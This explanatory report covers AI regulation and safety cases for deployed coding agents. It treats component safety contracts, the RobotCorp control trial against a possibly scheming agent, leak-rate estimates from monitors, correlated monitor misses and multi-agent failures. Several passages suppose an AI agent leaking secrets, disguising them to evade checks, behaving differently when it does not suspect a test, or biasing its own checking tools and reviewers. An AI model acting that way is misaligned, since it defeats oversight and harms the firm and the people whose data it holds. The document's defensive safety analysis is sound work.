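They take the problem of coverage more seriously. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a company far below the spending threshold could release a model that helps people make biological weapons. They concede they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules. Open weights widen the gap, because once someone has downloaded a model, rules about its developer's safety team have little effect on what that person does with it.

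The case for regulating companies seems strongest for risks that arise inside a frontier company, such as sabotage by its own agents, because these depend on its staff, security and all its models. The case is weaker for harm that depends on how a customer deploys a model. A sound safety process at the supplier makes its test results more credible, but the coding agent's firm still has to decide whether to give the agent access to a production database. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have a role, and they consider a mixed trigger, such as the one in SB 53, a sensible intermediate step.

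### An agent that works across many services

Suppose the firm, which also operates in Europe, asks its coding agent in 2028 to find a freelance tester. The agent advertises on a job site, reads the applications by email, checks work samples on a code-hosting service, rejects 40 people and pays the successful applicant through a payment service. It also sends one applicant's passport scan to another applicant.

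| Scheme | What it covers here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models | The supplier's assessment of systemic risks from agents with such tools | The passport scan, since one such leak is not a systemic risk |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | The firm's oversight, testing and logs for filtering applicants | Later uses of the same agent that are not high-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Each rejection that no person meaningfully reviewed | Whether the agent treated similar applicants alike |
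| SB 53 and RAISE | The supplier's framework and reports, if it is a frontier developer | The whole episode, unless it leads to a catastrophe |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Nothing, because the agent is not a companion | The whole episode |
| White House Accord | The supplier's safety team and auditor, if it signed | The instructions and permissions that the firm gave the agent |

Other parts of the GDPR cover the passport sent to the wrong person, because they require the firm to keep personal data secure whether a person or an agent sends the email. Older laws like the GDPR may handle many of an agent's ordinary mistakes better than laws about AI.

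None of the schemes in the table is triggered by the trajectory, although the mistake may be visible only in the trajectory. The job site sees an advertisement, the email provider a message with an attachment, and the payment service a transfer, so each could check its own part and find nothing wrong. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that helps authorities decide which bodies are qualified to certify which systems. The list creates no separate duties for agents.

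Some of the safety measures that the Code of Practice gives as examples could help connect these records. They include ways to identify models, communication protocols for agents and tools for monitoring incidents. If the job site and the payment service could both see which agent and firm were behind a request, an investigator could reconstruct the episode. But signatories can choose other measures.

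For now, the firm is the party most likely to hold the full record, provided it runs the agent itself. The high-risk rules would require it to keep the recruitment logs for at least six months. If the agent belonged to an outside vendor, the firm would need contractual access to the vendor's logs. Otherwise, it might learn of the leak only when an applicant complained.

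## Joining claims about different units in one safety case

To claim that its deployment is safe, the firm deploying the coding agent needs both the agent's logs and test results for the weights. It has the logs, but the supplier has most of the test results, and the firm usually can't repeat those tests. Car makers face the same problem when they buy a chip or a piece of software, and their industry has a standard way to handle it.

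### A guarantee and its assumptions

The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without knowledge of the vehicle it will go into. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, gives microcontrollers and communication software as examples. The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require of the part and how the vehicle maker will use it. It then writes a safety case showing that the part meets those requirements under those conditions, and lists both sets of assumptions in a safety manual. The vehicle maker, or integrator, checks that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that every "assumption of use" holds. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chipmaker Microchip, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of these assumptions.

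Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, write the arrangement as a contract ⟨A, G⟩, in which the part offers the guarantee G if the assumptions A are met. Let S be the claim about the whole system and R what the rest of the system has to do. The argument for S is then:

A ⇒ G (the supplier shows this)

A and R (the integrator shows these)

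(G and R) ⇒ S (the integrator shows this too)

If the integrator never checks A, the supplier's evidence can be flawless and still prove nothing about the car.

ZVEI's example of a steering lock shows how an assumption about a part becomes a requirement on the system around it. The lock must engage only when the car is standing still, and its software receives the speed from another computer. If a corrupted message gave a speed of zero on a motorway, the steering could lock, so the software accepts a zero only after checking the message's sequence number and checksum. Those checks can't detect a speed that the sender measured wrongly, so the engineers of the wider system must also supply a speed signal that meets the standard's strictest safety level.

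When an assumption fails, the integrator can reject the part or add a safety measure to compensate. Šljivo and colleagues also distinguish assumptions that every system must meet from those tied to one configuration. For example, a model supplier might require every customer to prevent outsiders from editing the system prompt, and offer a further guarantee only to customers who turn off network access.

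The comparison with cars has limits. ZVEI treats a software fault as either violating a safety requirement or not, without assigning a probability. A language model fails on some share of its inputs, so its supplier can usually guarantee only a failure rate, and the assumptions behind that guarantee have to cover the mix of requests. Unneeded functions are also harder to deal with in a language model. ISO 26262 accepts them if the integrator can ensure they stay inactive, for instance by checking that the application never calls them. A firm that wants a model only to fix bugs can't keep the model's knowledge of hacking inactive this way, because any text the model reads might activate it.

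Even a good safety case for a component is only part of the case for the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

### The robotics company trial

AI developers do not yet supply component safety cases with their models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether a customer could use the closest available substitute, DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming. In a 12-week exercise, four people played the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wanted a Gemini coding agent to write its robots'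 software.

DeepMind's safety case was little help to RobotCorp. Its claim was about Google's internal use and relied on Google's oversight, which RobotCorp would not receive with the model. As Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The reviewers of DeepMind's case had also taken severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million. Several objections to DeepMind's argument were still unanswered.

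The team therefore wrote a new case for a narrower use, in which only product developers have the agent. The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months of use is below 1 in 10,000. Half of this allowance goes to harm from malicious people, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

Sums like this show whether the parts of a case fit together. The parts of this case don't yet fit, because the team assigned the whole scheming share to harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems. The team acknowledges that it has not settled this split and that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target.

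Most of the case rests on controls around the agent. Every code change must trace back to an approved requirement, and several automated tools check it in an environment the agent cannot alter. Another analysis checks for harm spread across several changes. Two people review safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If harmful code still gets through, the robot's physical limits should keep it from hurting anyone. The evidence that these controls work is still "to be gathered", so the team changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the safety work.

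From this experience, Barrett and colleagues propose that AI developers tell customers under what conditions a safety claim holds and how the model can fail, and give them capability results they can use to decide how strong their controls should be. Developers should state the exact configuration tested for each result. The most useful component case would show that the model cannot cause the harm, whatever the oversight, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models. They know of no component case that relies on a model's good intentions instead.

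The trial is good evidence that DeepMind's case does not transfer to a customer. It is weaker evidence that a purpose-built component case would solve the problem, because no developer has written one and RobotCorp has no real robots or test results. The proposal would still help even if developers could offer no strong guarantee, because customers could design tests for the known failures a developer lists and check the assumptions it states.

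### What the top claim should be about

The top claim in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is an ethical one, that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected. Below it is a claim that the AI system "is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", both within and outside its intended setting. Claims about models sit below that, as modules that support the system claim.

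One example is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can harm a patient. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. When the developers penalised such changes during training, the share fell to 8%. They knew to measure dose changes because someone had first asked what could harm a patient.

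In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give a sample argument with a narrower top goal, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Their main criticism of existing AI safety cases is that developers test a finished model and call it safe because they found no problem. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They also object to splitting the argument by stage, for example into a separate safety case for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

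The objection from Feakins and colleagues need not rule out component cases. They accept that a safety case can include analyses of components, and a supplier could answer much of the objection by recording how it trained the model and why.

For the firm using the coding agent, the system claim in the BIG argument is the best starting point. A goal about catastrophe would not cover a leaked access key, which could still ruin the firm. The ethical claim becomes important if the firm uses the agent to filter job applicants, because they would bear the risk of unfair rejection while the firm saved time. But the firm can't support a claim about the system's "entire operational life" in January, when it doesn't know which weights its supplier will offer in June. It can make a claim for three months and renew it, provided it keeps the record of earlier decisions and failures.

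### A short case for the coding agent

The firm's top claim is the one from the opening section, which allows leaks of passwords or access keys in fewer than one in 100,000 trajectories from January to March, at 95% confidence. To establish this by counting leaks alone, the firm would need 300,000 clean trajectories. It can manage with fewer if it separates how often the agent tries to send a secret from how often the check on outgoing actions misses the attempt:

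leak rate = attempt rate × miss rate for those attempts.

Suppose the firm runs the agent for 19 days in December with dummy keys, and a judge finds no attempt to send one in 37,000 trajectories. The firm also stages 300 attempts, and the check blocks 293. The firm can then be 97.5% confident that the attempt rate is below one in 10,000, and 97.5% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. Together they limit such leaks to one in 200,000 trajectories, half of what the top claim allows. The other half is for leaks that this calculation omits, such as a key sent in pieces over several tasks.

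| Unit | Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Everything the agent sends outside passes through the check | Network rules, and a test of each known exit | The list of exits is complete |
| Model | The model does not disguise secrets to get them past a check | The supplier's tests with keys in reach | The model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Session | A key read in one task does not leave in pieces during later tasks | Staged sessions, with a check that remembers earlier tasks | The agent's notes do not carry a key into a new session |
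| Trajectory | The agent tries to send a secret in fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories | 37,000 reviewed trajectories from December | The judge notices attempts, and the work in January is similar |
| Action | The check misses fewer than 5% of attempts | 293 of 300 staged attempts blocked | Real attempts resemble the staged ones |

The firm uses the claims in the table in different ways. It multiplies the rates for trajectories and actions. The model claim supports the action claim, because staged attempts are a poor guide to real ones if the model hides the real ones. The deployment and session claims cover the leaks that the calculation leaves out. They depend on the design of the network and on the check's memory, not on a count of failures, so the firm can't show with these tests that half the allowance is enough.

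The firm needs about an eighth as many trajectories as it would for a direct count, but only because it assumes that the check performs as well on real attempts as on staged ones. If real attempts got past the check half the time, the limit would rise to one in 20,000 trajectories, or up to nine expected leaks in the quarter, while the top claim allows 1.8. The 95% confidence level accounts for chance variation in the tests but not for any of the doubts in the last column.

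The claim about the model looks weakest, because it concerns the model's disposition, which few customers could test well. The firm can rely less on this claim by blocking any outgoing data that the check cannot read, such as encrypted files. This would stop some legitimate work, but the engineers could send those files themselves.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the firm adds a second check, and each check misses 10% of attempts. The chance that both miss the same attempt is

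P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

As in the earlier example of an agent and its monitor, the checks together miss 1% of attempts if they fail independently and 10% if they always miss the same attempts.

Checks can fail together even if neither affects the other. Say that 90% of attempts are plain and 10% are hard to recognise. Each check misses 5% of the plain ones and 55% of the hard ones, which averages 10%. Within each group the checks fail independently. The share that gets past both is

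0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%,

more than three times the 1% that a simple multiplication gives. Some attempts are hard for both checks, so a miss by the first is a sign that the second will probably struggle too.

According to *AD-EYE* (2019), ISO 26262 lets automotive engineers lower the safety level required of a part by giving the same requirement to two elements, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers may not simply assume this independence, and part 9 of the standard includes a framework for finding failures that depend on one another (ISO, 2018).

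The RobotCorp team lists a shared weakness among its controls as an open, high-severity objection. It chose tools that work in different ways, but they can still miss the same defect, so the team plans to measure whether they do. The agent could also introduce a shared weakness. If it helps write two of the checking tools, both may have the same blind spot. Its descriptions of code changes may also steer both human reviewers away from the same problem. The team therefore counts a tool towards its diversity requirement only if the agent had no part in building it.

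The coding agent's firm can test for dependence by running both checks on the same 300 staged attempts. If each check misses 30 and the misses are independent, both should miss the same attempt about three times. If both miss the same 12 attempts, the joint miss rate is about 4%, and the firm should use that figure. The test can't reveal a shared weakness that none of the staged attempts triggers.

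The December trial has a similar problem. If the judge and the check use the same model, both may overlook a key inside a long web address. The judge would then miss the same attempts that the check lets through, and the measured leak rate would be too low. A judge from another developer would reduce this risk, and people could also read a sample of the trajectories that the judge passed.

Separate agents can also become linked through what they read. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared groups in which all nine agents received the same number with groups in which each received a different one. The numbers were the same overall, and in two of the models tested the agents chose each available service at nearly the same rate in both kinds of group. The groups' results still differed markedly, which could not be seen from the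 rates for single agents alone.

### Safe agents in an unsafe team

A team can also fail because nobody takes responsibility for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

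In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about five or less for two less capable models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

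In the transcripts, agents in teams kept to their own modules, tested the complete program less often, and were less likely to fix harm when they found it, which may explain why teams scored lower. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The link was much weaker for the recommender. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's result, which may have influenced what it counted as a discovery or a fix.

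Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. It raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team. All the models were Anthropic's, and every task forced a conflict between safety and business, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

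Each coder could offer a contract that guaranteed its own module if the others did their part, but nobody guaranteed the finished program. A claim that every helper follows its instructions would have been true of many of these teams.

The agents in that experiment had a common goal, whereas those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) worked for different people and shared a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the paper compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, when agents could message one another.

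| Setting | Measure | One agent per user | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers share a queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Patients need urgent appointments, and details arrive in several calls | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.2% | 84.6% |

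In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did. The request was sent to the agent that placed the final order in at least 94% of team runs, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47–67%. Many agents ordered before reading their messages.

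Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read everything. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these runs, compared with 45.5% when the cases were rerun unchanged. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the team's success rate across all scenarios to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. So separate agents do not necessarily do worse than a coordinator. But the remedies differed between settings, and when the agents belong to different companies, a firm may be unable to match the advantage a coordinator gets from seeing every request.

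The coding agent's safety case covers one agent at a time. If the firm lets the agent direct helpers, or lets 50 engineers' agents merge code into the same project, the case must also claim that someone tests the combined result before release and has the authority to stop the release. The evidence for this claim has to come from the whole team of agents working together, including how they handle a deliberately introduced fault that no single helper's instructions cover.

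### What a change reopens

A safety case is easier to maintain if it records which claims depend on which conditions. Šljivo and colleagues recommend reassessing all of a component's contracts when the component or the system's design changes. If someone only adds an assumption to a contract, it is enough to recheck the contracts about the same kind of behaviour, such as timing. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a safety case after each round of testing, but a person still has to notice when a change makes an old result irrelevant.

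RobotCorp's rule for the period in between is a good one for the coding agent. After any change to the model version, scaffold or permissions, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the new configuration passes its tests. The firm could also let a changed agent work inside the network while a person approves everything it sends out. The firm needs its supplier to promise advance notice of new weights, since it can't apply the rule to a change it doesn't know about.

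Each change below reopens the top claim, along with the supporting claims listed.

| Change | Supporting claims to reopen | Reason | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Model, session, trajectory and action | The new model may attempt leaks more often, or in forms that the checks miss | The network rules and the list of exits |
| New tool, such as one that publishes packages | Deployment, session, trajectory and action; also model, if the supplier tested with weaker tools | The tool may create an exit that no check covers | Test results for exits that the tool does not affect |
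| New users, such as sales staff | Session, trajectory and action | Vaguer requests and different data can change both the attempt rate and the miss rate | The model claim, if the supplier's assumptions cover these users |
| New monitor in place of the old check | Deployment, session, trajectory and action, plus any joint miss rate | It may not cover every exit or remember earlier tasks, and the agent may react differently to its blocks | The model claim, if it does not depend on the old check |
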